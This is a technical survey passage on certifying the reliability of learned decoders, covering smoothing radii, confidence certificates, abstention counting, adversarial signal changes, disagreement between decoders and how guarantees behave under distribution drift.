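| Cheap check | 51 | A limit on wrong acceptances, averaged over inputs |
| Lipschitz margin | 1 | A radius for this input, with certainty |

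At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the lower-compute check certified 56% of images and smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70%. The main attraction of a radius is that it holds for the input at hand. The check's result lacks this property, so a record shouldn't list it as a stability radius.

Ordinary smoothing can also take little compute if a small radius is enough. Zargarbashi and colleagues used σ = 0.5, where a radius of 0.14 needs a lower limit of only 61%, which 14 unanimous votes achieve at α = 0.001. A designer could therefore start with a few dozen votes and save the long count for inputs that fail, as long as the two attempts split the failure probability between them.

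### A stable answer can be wrong

A decoder can be perfectly stable and still be no more accurate than a guess. In the three-copy code, a decoder that always returns 1 has an infinite radius at every input but is right half the time.

A useless decoder can have a high average radius over a test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can reach any average radius, given enough votes, even though the average counts wrong answers as zero. In their example, with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 votes per input, the constant classifier averages 0.565, while one that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every input right averages 0.544. With 100 votes the constant classifier has the lower average, but with 200 it has the higher one again. They recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares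 instead.

Radius and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, smoothed a classifier that flags patients for high-risk care. When they raised the noise tenfold, the median radius rose from 4.15 to 13.10, but accuracy fell from 99.84% to 81.95% and the abstention rate rose from 0.09% to 8.12%. These radii appear to be in years of patient age, because the 1,000 votes they used could certify a radius of at most 0.26 in the classifier's standardised units at the lowest noise level.

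### Certifying the confidence as well

The vote also discards the network's confidence. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the vote counts an answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99%. An input can therefore have a large radius even when the network's confidence in its answer is low on every noisy copy.

Their method averages the network's scores over the noisy copies and certifies that this average stays above a chosen level. The simplest version uses only the average, and must allow for the possibility that the scores are a mixture of ones and zeros. A better version also uses their distribution. Suppose all 100,000 copies give the answer a score of 0.55, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

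| What the certificate covers | Radius |
|---|---|
| The answer, from votes | 0.95 |
| An average score above 0.5, using only the average | At most 0.03 |
| An average score above 0.5, using the distribution | 0.29 |

With unlimited copies the last radius would be infinite, because the scores would show that the network is equally unsure almost everywhere.

Certifying a score doesn't calibrate it, so a certified level of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right.

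Certifying a level above one half helps with a different problem, abstention. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change smaller than the radius, although it cannot produce a different answer, can bring the vote close to a tie, and a receiver that counts a limited number of votes will then often abstain.

The radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)) certifies that the winner's probability stays above a level τ. For 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25, it is 0.95 at τ = 0.5, 0.63 at τ = 0.9 and 0.37 at τ = 0.99. Raising τ guarantees higher confidence but gives smaller radii and certifies fewer inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which extends smoothing to inputs such as images combined with text, describes the same trade-off. A record with both a radius and an abstention flag should make clear whether the radius covers only the answer or the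 flag too.

### Keeping abstentions in the count

Smoothing abstains when the vote is close, which is also when the radius would be smallest. Leaving these inputs out of a summary therefore makes the decoder look more stable than it is. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, the decoder abstains on 100, gets 750 right and gets 150 wrong. At a radius of 0.5, it certifies 450 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones. The certified share is 55% of the inputs it answered, but 49.5% of all inputs. If only right answers count as certified, those shares fall to 50% and 45%.

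| Figure reported | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certified, among all inputs | 450/1,000 | 45% |
| Right and certified, among answered inputs | 450/900 | 50% |
| Certified, among answered inputs | 495/900 | 55% |
| Certified, among right answers | 450/750 | 60% |

Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, which counts abstentions and errors as failures. When *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) averages radii, it includes inputs whose winning class has a probability below one half and gives them a radius of zero.

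Published comparisons sometimes mix these denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measures a classifier's robustness in simulated attacks only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, but measures certified accuracy on all inputs. Robustness exceeds certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that the certificate is conservative. The difference in denominators, which the paper mentions, probably accounts for some of the gap.

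### Worst-case changes to a radio signal

A certificate gives a lower limit on the true radius, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. Lei and colleagues looked for such upper limits in learned channel decoders. They searched for the most damaging changes to received signals, and report limiting their length to a thousandth of the length (the norm) of the signal itself. These are their results for the transformer decoder CrossMPT, on a code that protects 24 message bits with 49 transmitted ones, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB:

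| Change to the received signal | One frame error in |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 frames |
| Random noise of the same size | 9,800 frames |
| One harmful change, the same for every signal | 640 frames |
| The worst change found for each signal | 26 frames |

A frame is one whole codeword. Lei and colleagues tested a million frames, so the first figure is based on about 20 errors, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The danger doesn't require an attacker, because steady interference or a hardware fault could add much the same distortion to every signal. Classical decoders did much better, although they were tested only on changes designed for a learned decoder.

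The stated size of the changes is hard to reconcile with two of these figures. The inequality behind smoothing also applies to the channel's own Gaussian noise. For any decoder that fails with probability p, adding a change of length r that doesn't depend on the noise can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Here the channel noise has σ = 0.51 and a typical signal has length 7.8, so the stated size gives r ≈ 0.008. An error rate of one in 50,000 could then rise to at most about one in 47,000.

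Random noise would have to be at least 2.5% of the signal's length to produce one error in 9,800, and the shared harmful change would have to be about 7% to produce one in 640. The changes were therefore probably larger than stated, or the tests differed in some other way from their description. The inequality doesn't cover changes tailored to each signal, so it doesn't rule out one error in 26. The ranking of the four conditions still suggests that random noise is a poor test of worst-case stability, but the figure of one thousandth needs checking before anyone relies on it.

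Smoothing could give this decoder a certified radius, but the receiver would have to add noise to each frame and decode many noisy copies of it. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to the channel's 0.51 is equivalent to lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 6 dB to about 5 dB, where CrossMPT made one frame error in 1,500. For most frames, the decoder would probably still give the same output on nearly all the copies, which would certify a radius many times larger than 0.008. The majority output could also be right more often than the output from a single noisy copy.

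### Uncertain noise rates

*Analyzing Decoders for Quantum Error Correction* (Molavi, Saad and Albarghouthi, 2026) certifies how a quantum decoder's average error rate responds to noisier hardware by finding the highest error rate over a range of noise parameters. A radius around one input doesn't provide this information.

In the three-copy code, let the three copies flip with separate probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. The majority is wrong with probability

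x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

If each flip probability is 0.1, the error rate is 2.8%. If each can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11, the error rate is highest when all three are 0.11, where it reaches 3.4%. A 10% rise in the flip probabilities therefore raises the error rate by about 20%, because most errors involve exactly two flips and 1.1² is 1.21.

Real circuits have many more parameters. Molavi and colleagues list combinations of faults, starting with the smallest, and run the decoder on each resulting syndrome to see whether it fails. To get an upper bound on the error rate, they assume that every untested combination causes a failure, and for the lower bound they assume that none does. The error rate is linear in each noise parameter separately, so it reaches its maximum with every parameter at one end of its range. Their largest case, a distance-3 surface code with three rounds of measurement,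 has 286 parameters and so 2²⁸⁶ combinations of endpoints. They avoid checking most of these by proving, for one parameter after another, that raising it can only increase the error rate or can only reduce it.

One study let every noise rate vary by 10% either way and tested three conventional decoders on six small circuits. The largest increase over the nominal error rate was 21.7% for PyMatching, a matching decoder, and 21.6% for BP-OSD, which is based on belief propagation. Both are close to the 21% expected when two faults cause a failure. Relay-BP, which is also based on belief propagation, reached 28.6%. In one circuit, Relay-BP was more accurate than BP-OSD at the nominal rates but less robust to changes in them, so a comparison at fixed noise rates could favour the wrong decoder for hardware that drifts.

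None of the three is a learned decoder, but the method only has to run the decoder on chosen syndromes, so it should also work for a small neural one. The method's guarantee covers changes in the rates of faults in the model, but not kinds of fault that the model leaves out.

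## Using disagreement between decoders

When two decoders give different answers to the same input and only one answer can be right, we know that at least one decoder is wrong without knowing the right answer. So if the decoders have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a share D of inputs, then D ≤ e₁ + e₂, and the larger error rate is at least D/2. For example, if they disagree on 4% of inputs, at least one of them errs on at least 2%, but we can't tell which from the disagreement rate alone.

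The binomial limit gives a certified lower bound on the worse decoder's error rate. If two decoders disagree on 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, their disagreement rate D is above 3.0% with 95% confidence, so the worse decoder errs on at least 1.5% of inputs. These inputs can come from live use, so the bound holds even if they don't resemble older data.

Agreement alone gives no upper bound on either decoder's error rate, because both may fail together. Two identical copies of a network never disagree, however often they are wrong. An upper bound requires outside knowledge about one of the decoders. The two error rates can differ by at most the disagreement rate D. If a trusted decoder errs on at most 0.5% of current inputs and a second decoder disagrees with it on 0.3%, the second errs on at most 0.8%. A system that answers only when both decoders agree has an undetected error rate no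 higher than the better decoder's error rate.

Disagreement has to be measured between decoded values or meanings, because outputs that differ don't always conflict. Two quantum corrections can differ physically but have the same effect on the stored value, and two differently worded sentences from a language model can both be right.

In the three-copy code, the majority vote and the decoder that reads only the last copy disagree on 9% of inputs. Their error rates are 2.8% and 10%, so the lower bound of 4.5% holds but is loose. When they agree, the majority vote is wrong 2.1% of the time. When the copies are split, the majority vote's confidence is 0.90 whether or not the last copy agrees with it. A second decoder that reads the same input can't improve the first decoder's probability if that probability is exact, and helps only if the first decoder has used the input imperfectly.

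### Shared and unshared failures

Dentelski (2026), in *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*, the November revision discussed earlier, found that the network and correlated matching disagreed on at most 1.7% of syndromes, and on less than 1% when there were as many measurement rounds as the code distance. With only two possible outcomes, D = e₁ + e₂ − 2s, where s is the share of inputs on which both fail. The last two columns below follow from this formula and the published failure counts:

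| Distance and matching decoder | Network errors | Matching errors | Share of matching failures that the network shares | Disagreements | Errors when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, correlated | 0.94% | 1.09% | 60% | 0.72% | 0.66% |
| 7, correlated | 0.73% | 0.60% | 52% | 0.71% | 0.31% |
| 9, correlated | 0.41% | 0.31% | 46% | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 9, standard | 0.41% | 0.68% | 28% | 0.71% | 0.19% |

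At distance 9, withholding the 0.44% of outputs on which the network and correlated matching disagree would remove 54% of matching's failures and 66% of the network's. Matching's own confidence score, the gap, works about as well. Withholding the same number of outputs with the smallest gaps would remove roughly half of matching's failures, judging by its fitted calibration curve.

Replacing standard matching with correlated matching raised the proportion of matching's failures shared with the network from 28% to 46%. Shared failures still fell, from about 189,000 to 141,000 per 100 million syndromes, but failures of matching alone fell much further, from 487,000 to 166,000. The better noise model mainly removed mistakes that the network didn't make, so comparing the decoders catches a smaller share of the failures that remain.

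Dentelski also exchanged the confidence scores, using each decoder's score to rank the other's failures. In one version the score ignores the other decoder's answer. In another it becomes negative when the two answers differ, so confidence in the opposite answer counts against an output. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a right output ranks above a wrong one:

| Whose failures | Own score | Other decoder's score, ignoring its answer | Other decoder's score, negative if they disagree |
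|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, distance 5 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| Network, distance 5 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.973 |
| Matching, distance 9 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Network, distance 9 | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.995 |

At distance 9, the signed score from matching ranks the network's failures better than the network's own score does. In a quarter of the network's failures, matching gives odds above 100 to 1 in favour of its own answer, and it is right in 81% of these cases. A second decoder should therefore report its confidence along with its answer.

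The network's most confident errors are harder to catch. Among the 40% of syndromes on which the distance-9 network was most confident, it failed 46 times. Matching also failed on 35 of those 46, so checking whether the two decoders agreed would have caught only the other 11. Matching was typically much less confident on the 35 shared failures than on its own most confident 40% of syndromes, so its confidence score could have helped flag them.

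### Sources of a second opinion

A second decoder costs computing time, and its value depends on how different its mistakes are.

| Second opinion | Extra cost per input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copies of the network | One run per copy | Same architecture and similar training data |
| A decoder of another family | One run of that decoder | Same observation, and often the same assumed noise |
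| The same decoder on a transformed input | One run per transformation | Same learned weights |
| A slower trusted decoder, called at low confidence | A slow run on some inputs | No check on confident errors |

The simplest option is to compare retrained copies of the same decoder. Kim and colleagues varied the members of their brain-signal ensemble by resampling the training recordings, dropping electrodes and shifting the signals slightly in time. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.18 for the single network EEGNet, 0.14 for eight networks and 0.10 for 64, so going from eight networks to 64 improved it no more than going from one to eight. The error rate at half coverage was 13% with both 32 and 64 networks.

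An ensemble can also separate disagreement between its members from uncertainty they all share. To measure the disagreement, Kim and colleagues subtract the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction. If one network gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. If both give 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero, although the average prediction is the same. A low value doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because all the members were trained on the same person's recordings and a displaced electrode could cause the same error in all of them.

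Testing a decoder on transformed inputs can produce uninformative agreement. Reversing the signs of the received values wherever some codeword has a 1 should change the decoded message in a known way. The transformer decoders that Lei and colleagues studied always pass this test, even when they decode wrongly, because they take in only the sizes of the received values and the syndrome, which the reversal leaves unchanged. Reordering the positions so that codewords remain codewords, such as by swapping two copies in the three-copy code, is a real test if the network treats the positions differently. The vote in randomised smoothing is another test that transforms the input, in this case by adding noise.

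### Falling back on a trusted decoder

A trusted decoder may be too slow to run on every input. Choudhary, Innan and colleagues (2026), in *MDQEC-QAS*, trained one network on four small quantum codes to imitate conventional decoders, which they call teachers. For the largest code, the system used the teacher's correction whenever the network's confidence was below 0.80. These are the results for that code:

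| Test condition | Answered by the network | Failures relative to the teacher, network alone | With fallback | Confident corrections that differ from the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99.9% | 12.1 times | 1.7 times | 0.02% |
| New physical error rate | 64.5% | 14.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.3% |
| New kind of noise | 73.6% | 14.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.8% |
| Only 5% of this code's examples in training | 42.0% | 32.3 times | 3.8 times | 8.3% |

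Fallback prevents most of the extra failures, but in the last row the system still fails almost four times as often as the teacher. The network was confident on 42% of inputs in that row, and 8.3% of its corrections on those inputs differed from the teacher's. Some of the differing corrections may have had the same effect on the stored value as the teacher's, so 8.3% is not a failure rate.

The figures in each row come from different inputs, which matters most in the first row. Sending 0.1% of inputs to the teacher can prevent failures on at most 0.1% of inputs, which could reduce the ratio from 12.1 to 1.7 only if the teacher failed on about one input in 10,000 or fewer. But the failure ratios come from separate simulations at physical error rates of up to 10%, where such a small code fails far more often, so the network probably fell back on the teacher more often there.

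A ratio near 1 is also easy to achieve by rarely using the learned decoder, since sending every input to the teacher would give exactly 1. One of Choudhary and colleagues' quantum-circuit decoders reached 1.05 in the last condition, but it sent 84% of inputs to the teacher.

Fallback never compares the decoders on confident outputs, so it can't reveal confident errors. A designer can fix this by also sending a small random sample of confident inputs to the trusted decoder. In the last condition, about 83 of the first 1,000 sampled corrections would differ from the teacher's. Adding the sample's disagreement rate to a bound on the trusted decoder's error rate for confident inputs gives an upper bound on the learned decoder's error rate for those inputs.

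### Counting agreeing parts

More votes for an answer don't necessarily make it safe, as a study of image classifiers shows. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used artificial birds from 50 classes, each with its own combination of five parts. A separate network read each part, and the test images came from classes absent from training. One rule accepted the best-scoring class whenever at least two parts matched it. Pooled over three sets of unseen classes, its results were:

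| Matching parts | Accepted answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 890 | 57% |
| 3 | 1,411 | 17% |
| 4 | 1,863 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 812 | 0.1% |

Several classes share the same two or three parts, which explains the first two rows. Misreadings can't explain them, because the networks read the parts almost perfectly. Two of the parts have four and three variants, giving only 12 combinations, so each combination fits about four classes on average. A stricter rule answered only if exactly one class matched every part that the networks could read. With the same readings, it answered 52% of images and got 0.5% of those wrong. The counting rule, keeping only its best-supported answers to reach the same coverage, got 3.7% wrong.

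Ngo and colleagues therefore count the readings that rule out the closest rival, a measure much like the distance between codewords. If at least d readings rule out each rival, a wrong answer requires at least d misreadings. With m readings that err independently with probability ε, the chance of d or more misreadings is at most the number of ways to choose d of the m readings, times ε^d. For five readings and ε = 1%, the bound is 5% for d = 1 and 0.1% for d = 2.

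That calculation assumes independent errors, an assumption that failed on real traffic signs. All 29 accepted answers with d = 2 were wrong, and in 16 of them a single network had misread both the pictogram and the text. In the bird tests, with matched training, 5.6% of accepted answers were wrong when the networks read their parts from the whole image, compared with 0.5% when they read them from a crop around the part. These votes come from parts of one image, but separate decoders can also share a cause of error.

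### Estimating the error rate without labels

Disagreement can estimate an error rate as well as bound it, but only under further assumptions. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same architecture twice on the same data in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021). The rate at which the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test inputs was a good estimate of their error rate.

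They show that this follows if an ensemble of such networks is well calibrated. If 80% of trained networks answer 1 and 20% answer 0 on each input in a group, calibration means that 1 is right for 80% of those inputs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability.

The three-copy code violates this assumption. Every well-trained network learns the majority rule, so the networks never disagree and the estimate is zero, while the true error rate is 2.8%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, also point out that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when the estimate is most needed, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

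Dentelski's 2026 counts allow a rough test of disagreement as an estimate of the error rate, although the decoders came from different families rather than from two training runs. With two outcomes and equal error rates, disagreement equals the error rate only if exactly half of each decoder's failures are shared with the other. For the network and correlated matching, the disagreement rate was 0.71, 1.06 and 1.22 times their average error rate at distances 5, 7 and 9. Disagreement would therefore have given the right order of magnitude, but the unlabelled data can't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

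Disagreement may be more dependable for ranking error rates than for estimating them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested it on two shifted image datasets where the calibration assumption failed. The rank correlation between predicted and true performance was still 0.926 on one and 0.979 on the other, and it was higher on the dataset with the worse calibration. But a high rank correlation is weak evidence that the estimated error rates are accurate, because estimates of 2%, 4% and 6% would rank true error rates of 20%, 40% and 60% perfectly.

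Baek and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that when many networks' accuracy on new inputs is roughly a linear function of their accuracy on inputs from before the shift, agreement between pairs of networks usually follows nearly the same line. The agreement line can be fitted without labels, then used to estimate a network's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on labelled old ones. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of old inputs and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 94% and 78%. Each extra point of agreement on old inputs then goes with two on new ones, so a network with 92% accuracy on old inputs should have about 74% on new ones.

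The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. Without labels, a designer can check whether the agreement points form a line, but not whether accuracy follows that line. Baek and colleagues found the pattern across a wide range of networks and datasets, but don't claim it is universal.

Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), aim for an upper bound on the error rate instead. They train a second model, a critic, to agree with the decoder on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. If the critic disagrees on 2% of old inputs and 14% of new ones, the discrepancy is 12 percentage points. A decoder with a 3% error rate on old inputs then has an error rate of at most 15% on new ones, plus an allowance for sampling error.

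The bound assumes that the true answers produce no larger a discrepancy than the critic does. The argument for this is that the critic is trained to find the decoder's weak points, while the true answers aren't chosen to exploit them. The assumption is much less safe under attack, because an attacker chooses inputs to make a particular decoder fail.

All three methods miss drift that changes the correct outputs but leaves the distribution of inputs the same, as does any method that uses only unlabelled inputs. Suppose the sender in the three-copy code starts transmitting 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1. If both bits are equally common, the received strings have the same distribution as before, so every rate of agreement stays the same and no critic can find a discrepancy. But the majority decoder's error rate rises from 2.8% to 97.2%.

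### Mixing learned and classical decoders

Attacks give a reason to take the second opinion from another family. Lei and colleagues designed harmful changes to received signals for the transformer decoder ECCT and tried the same changes on other decoders. These are their results at 6 dB for a code with 60 message bits in 121 transmitted ones:

| Decoder | Type | One frame error in, without attack | Under the attack on ECCT |
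|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | Transformer | 11,000 frames | 17 frames |
| CrossMPT | Transformer | 17,000 frames | 55 frames |
| DDECC | Diffusion model | 14,000 frames | 73 frames |
| Sum-product | Belief propagation | 15,000 frames | 10,000 frames |
| Min-sum | Simplified belief propagation | 2,000 frames | 1,300 frames |

The attack transfers to both of the other learned decoders but has little effect on the classical ones. Suppose a receiver outputs a frame only when two decoders agree. Under this attack, up to one frame in 55 could pass with an error if the receiver pairs ECCT with CrossMPT, but at most one in 10,000 if it pairs ECCT with sum-product, because sum-product would also have to be wrong. With the second pairing, the receiver would withhold about 6% of frames, nearly all of which ECCT got wrong. Sum-product is about as accurate as the learned decoders on this code, so this pairing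 has little downside when there is no attack.

Even leaving aside the doubts about the size of these changes, the case for mixing families is limited because Lei and colleagues did not design any attack for the classical decoders, or for a learned and a classical decoder together. An attacker who knew that a receiver used both could search for a change that fools both, and these results don't show how hard such a change would be to find.

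The classical decoder may also be much less accurate than the learned one. On another code, with 64 message bits in each 128-bit codeword, sum-product decodes one frame in 680 incorrectly without an attack, while CrossMPT decodes one in 10,000 incorrectly. More than nine in ten disagreements would then be sum-product's mistakes, so withholding every disputed frame would mostly discard correct answers from CrossMPT.

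Mixing decoder families can't expose errors caused by the channel itself. When noise brings the received signal closer to another codeword than to the one sent, every good decoder returns the same wrong codeword.

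## What each kind of drift does to the guarantees

Drift can change the inputs a decoder receives, the correct answers for those inputs, or both. Suppose a decoder for the three-copy code answers only unanimous inputs and gives each answer a confidence of 0.9986, because it assumes independent flips at a rate of 0.1.

### A noisier channel and an inverting fault

If the flip rate rises to 0.3, all three copies agree on only 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of inputs, down from 73%. They agree on the wrong value for 0.3³ = 2.7% of inputs, so the selective risk is 0.027/0.37 = 7.3%, up from 0.14%. Answers are about fifty times as likely to be wrong, but coverage has halved, so anyone who counts abstentions would notice the change.

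Suppose the flip rate stays at 0.1, but a fault inverts all three copies together 5% of the time. Inversion turns 111 into 000 and 110 into 001, so copies that agreed still agree and coverage stays at 73%. If the sender uses both bits equally often, each string also arrives as often as before. A unanimous answer is wrong if all three copies flipped without the fault, or if none flipped and the fault occurred. This happens on 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.729 = 3.74% of inputs, so the selective risk is 0.0374/0.73 = 5.1%.

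| | As certified | Flip rate of 0.3 | 5% of inputs inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 73% | 37% | 73% |
| Disagreement with a decoder that reads only the last copy | 9% | 21% | 9% |
| Confidence given to each answer | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 |
| Stability radius of each answer | 1 flip | 1 flip | 1 flip |
| Selective risk | 0.14% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Undetected error rate | 0.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

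The inverting fault causes more undetected errors than the noisier channel, even though selective risk is lower under the fault, because the decoder still answers as often as before. Such faults are realistic, since the faulty gates in Czabán and colleagues' tests had a similar effect.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot certify accuracy

The inverting fault is a special case of a general argument, which has four premises:

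1. A label-free certificate uses only old labelled data, new inputs and the decoder's outputs for them.
2. Two worlds are possible, one with the fault and one without, and they have the same old data and the same distribution of new inputs.
3. The right answers differ between the two worlds, so the selective risk is 5.1% with the fault and 0.14% without it.
4. The certificate has to hold in both worlds with a probability of at least 95%.

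The certificate uses only information that is unaffected by the fault, so it returns any given limit equally often with and without the fault. To hold when the fault is present, it must return a limit of at least 5.1% at least 95% of the time. It therefore returns limits that high just as often when the fault is absent, although 0.14% would then be enough.

If the drift can be of any kind, then for any decoder and any stream of inputs, it's possible that every answer is wrong. A valid certificate has to cover that case, so it must nearly always return an error limit of 100%, which is useless.

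*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets. A set that lists every answer always contains the right one, so sets can stay valid under drift by becoming less informative. Suppose the sets must contain the right answer for 90% of the inputs in each class. Class A certainly includes 10% of inputs. Another 20% look different, and either all or none of them belong to class A.

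If the whole uncertain group belongs to class A, that class makes up 30% of inputs. The sets may omit it for at most 3% of inputs, so they have to list it for at least 85% of the group. A label-free method can't distinguish this case from one where none of the group belongs to class A, so it has to list class A just as often in both. In the second case, this adds an average of 0.17 useless answers per set. More unlabelled data would not reduce this number.

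Every repair avoids the argument by giving something up:

| Repair | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Labelling some new inputs and certifying again | The restriction to unlabelled data |
| Reweighting old examples to resemble the new inputs | Worlds in which the right answer for a given input has changed |
| Certifying each class separately | Worlds in which the inputs within a class have changed |
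| Adding a fixed allowance to the limit | Worlds with more drift than the allowance covers |
| Training a critic to disagree with the decoder | Worlds in which the true answers conflict with the decoder more than the critic does |
| Abstaining, or listing every answer | An informative output |

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute the assumption behind a repair, but they can't confirm it. In the three-copy code, 0 and 1 each produce a unanimous string 73% of the time. A fall in coverage to 37% therefore rules out label shift, because changing how often the sender sends each bit would leave coverage at 73%.

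But suppose the sender transmits 1 for 80% of messages and the inverting fault appears. The received strings then have the same distribution as if the sender had cut its share of 1s to 77% and the channel were working normally. An observer can see that something has changed but can't tell which change occurred, so the selective risk could be 5.1% or 0.14%.

Using a visible change to estimate the risk also requires assumptions. Flip rates of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a coverage of 37%, and the same distribution of inputs if both bits are equally common, but the selective risk at 0.7 is 92.7%.

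### What survives in each field

The table shows which guarantees still hold if nobody repairs anything. "Can fail" means some shifts of that kind break the guarantee and others don't.

| Field or certificate | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Holds if exact for each input; otherwise can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Stability radius | Holds | Holds | Holds |
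| Agreement | A conflict still proves an error | A conflict still proves an error | A conflict still proves an error |
| Input fit | Often changes | Often changes | May not change |
| Abstention flag | As reliable as the confidence behind it | As reliable as the confidence behind it | As reliable as the confidence behind it |
| Selective risk or set coverage, averaged over all inputs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
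| Selective error or set coverage within each class | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |

Whether confidence stays correct under covariate shift depends on whether it was calibrated for each input or only on average. Suppose a filter discards half of all unanimous strings before they reach a decoder that answers every input. Confidences of 0.90 for 110 and 0.9986 for 111 remain correct, because the filter doesn't change the probability of each sent bit given the string. A decoder that gave every input the average confidence of 0.972 was also calibrated before the filter, but afterwards only 95.7% of its answers are right.

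The radius holds under all three kinds of shift because it depends only on the decoder and the input at hand. Some proofs of a radius, however, cover only certain inputs. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) proves one for a decision tree with gradual boundaries, but only in regions where the input stays within the range of the training data. Inputs that drift out of this range lose their radius, but a system can detect this by checking each input, without labels.

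When two decoders are compared, the only conclusion that survives drift is that at least one is wrong when they disagree. The error rate when they agree was estimated from old data, and the inverting fault raises it without changing how often they agree.

### Errors counted class by class

Label shift can break a limit on the overall selective risk even when the channel hasn't changed. Suppose the channel flips each copy of a 0 with probability 0.2 and each copy of a 1 with probability 0.05, and the decoder answers only unanimous inputs. The sender then goes from using both bits equally to sending 0 for 90% of messages:

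| | Equal use of both bits | 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Selective error for sent 0s | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Selective error for sent 1s | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Overall selective risk | 0.59% | 1.3% |
| Error rate among answers of 1 | 0.92% | 7.7% |

A certificate that the overall selective risk is below 1% would now be false. The errors within each class stay the same because they depend only on what the channel does to that bit.

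Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, turn this into a guarantee for two-class problems. Their method uses labelled calibration examples from each class to set two thresholds on a score, and abstains when the score falls between them. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, both selective errors are below their limits, and this still holds under label shift. The overall selective risk is a weighted average of the two errors, so it stays below the larger limit however common each class becomes.

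The guarantee can still mislead users. In the last row of the table, 7.7% of the decoded 1s are wrong, although neither class has a selective error above 1.5%. Most of the sent bits are now 0s, so even a small error rate among them produces many false 1s relative to the few true ones. A user who receives a 1 needs the error rate among decoded 1s, which changes with the class frequencies.

Certifying two errors at once also reduces coverage. In one of Rava and Gang's simulations, the scores of the two classes followed Gaussian distributions two standard deviations apart, and both limits were 10%. The method withheld 42% of answers, compared with 19% for the best rule that knows the exact distributions. It was also cautious, exceeding a limit in at most 0.5% of runs across all the Gaussian simulations, although the guarantee allowed 5%.

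Real drift is rarely pure label shift. Han and colleagues compared prediction sets that use one threshold for all classes with sets that use a separate threshold for each class. Both kinds used only labels from before the shift and aimed for 90% set coverage:

| Shift | Average set coverage, one threshold | Lowest class, one threshold | Lowest class, separate thresholds | Average set size, one threshold → separate |
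|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88% | 70% | 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98% | 19% | 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97% | 46% | 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

Separate thresholds restored coverage for the worst class when the shift was from clip art to photographs, but did not help when the dataset and sensor changed. Han and colleagues note that the old thresholds gave no advance indication of which outcome to expect. An average of 98% with one class at 19% is a good reason to report set coverage by class, whatever the shift.

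### A certified classifier under controlled drift

Priye and colleagues tested certificates under shifts of known size, using a classifier that sorts user requests into categories. They aimed for a precision of 90% (a selective risk of at most 10%). Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, made up 6.25% of the original data. When their share rose to 30% and the thresholds stayed the same, precision fell to 75.3%.

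Precision can fall even if the classifier treats every request as it did before. If out-of-scope requests caused all the errors and precision had been 95%, raising their share from 6.25% to 30% would lower precision to about 75%. Reweighting the old examples with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. With estimated proportions, coverage was 68.7% and precision was 86.7%, below the target.

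Priye and colleagues simulated conditional shift by turning a share of the confident right answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. Reweighting can't help, because the inputs are no more or less common than before. When they changed 5% of those answers, new thresholds based on fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3% with 51.7% coverage.

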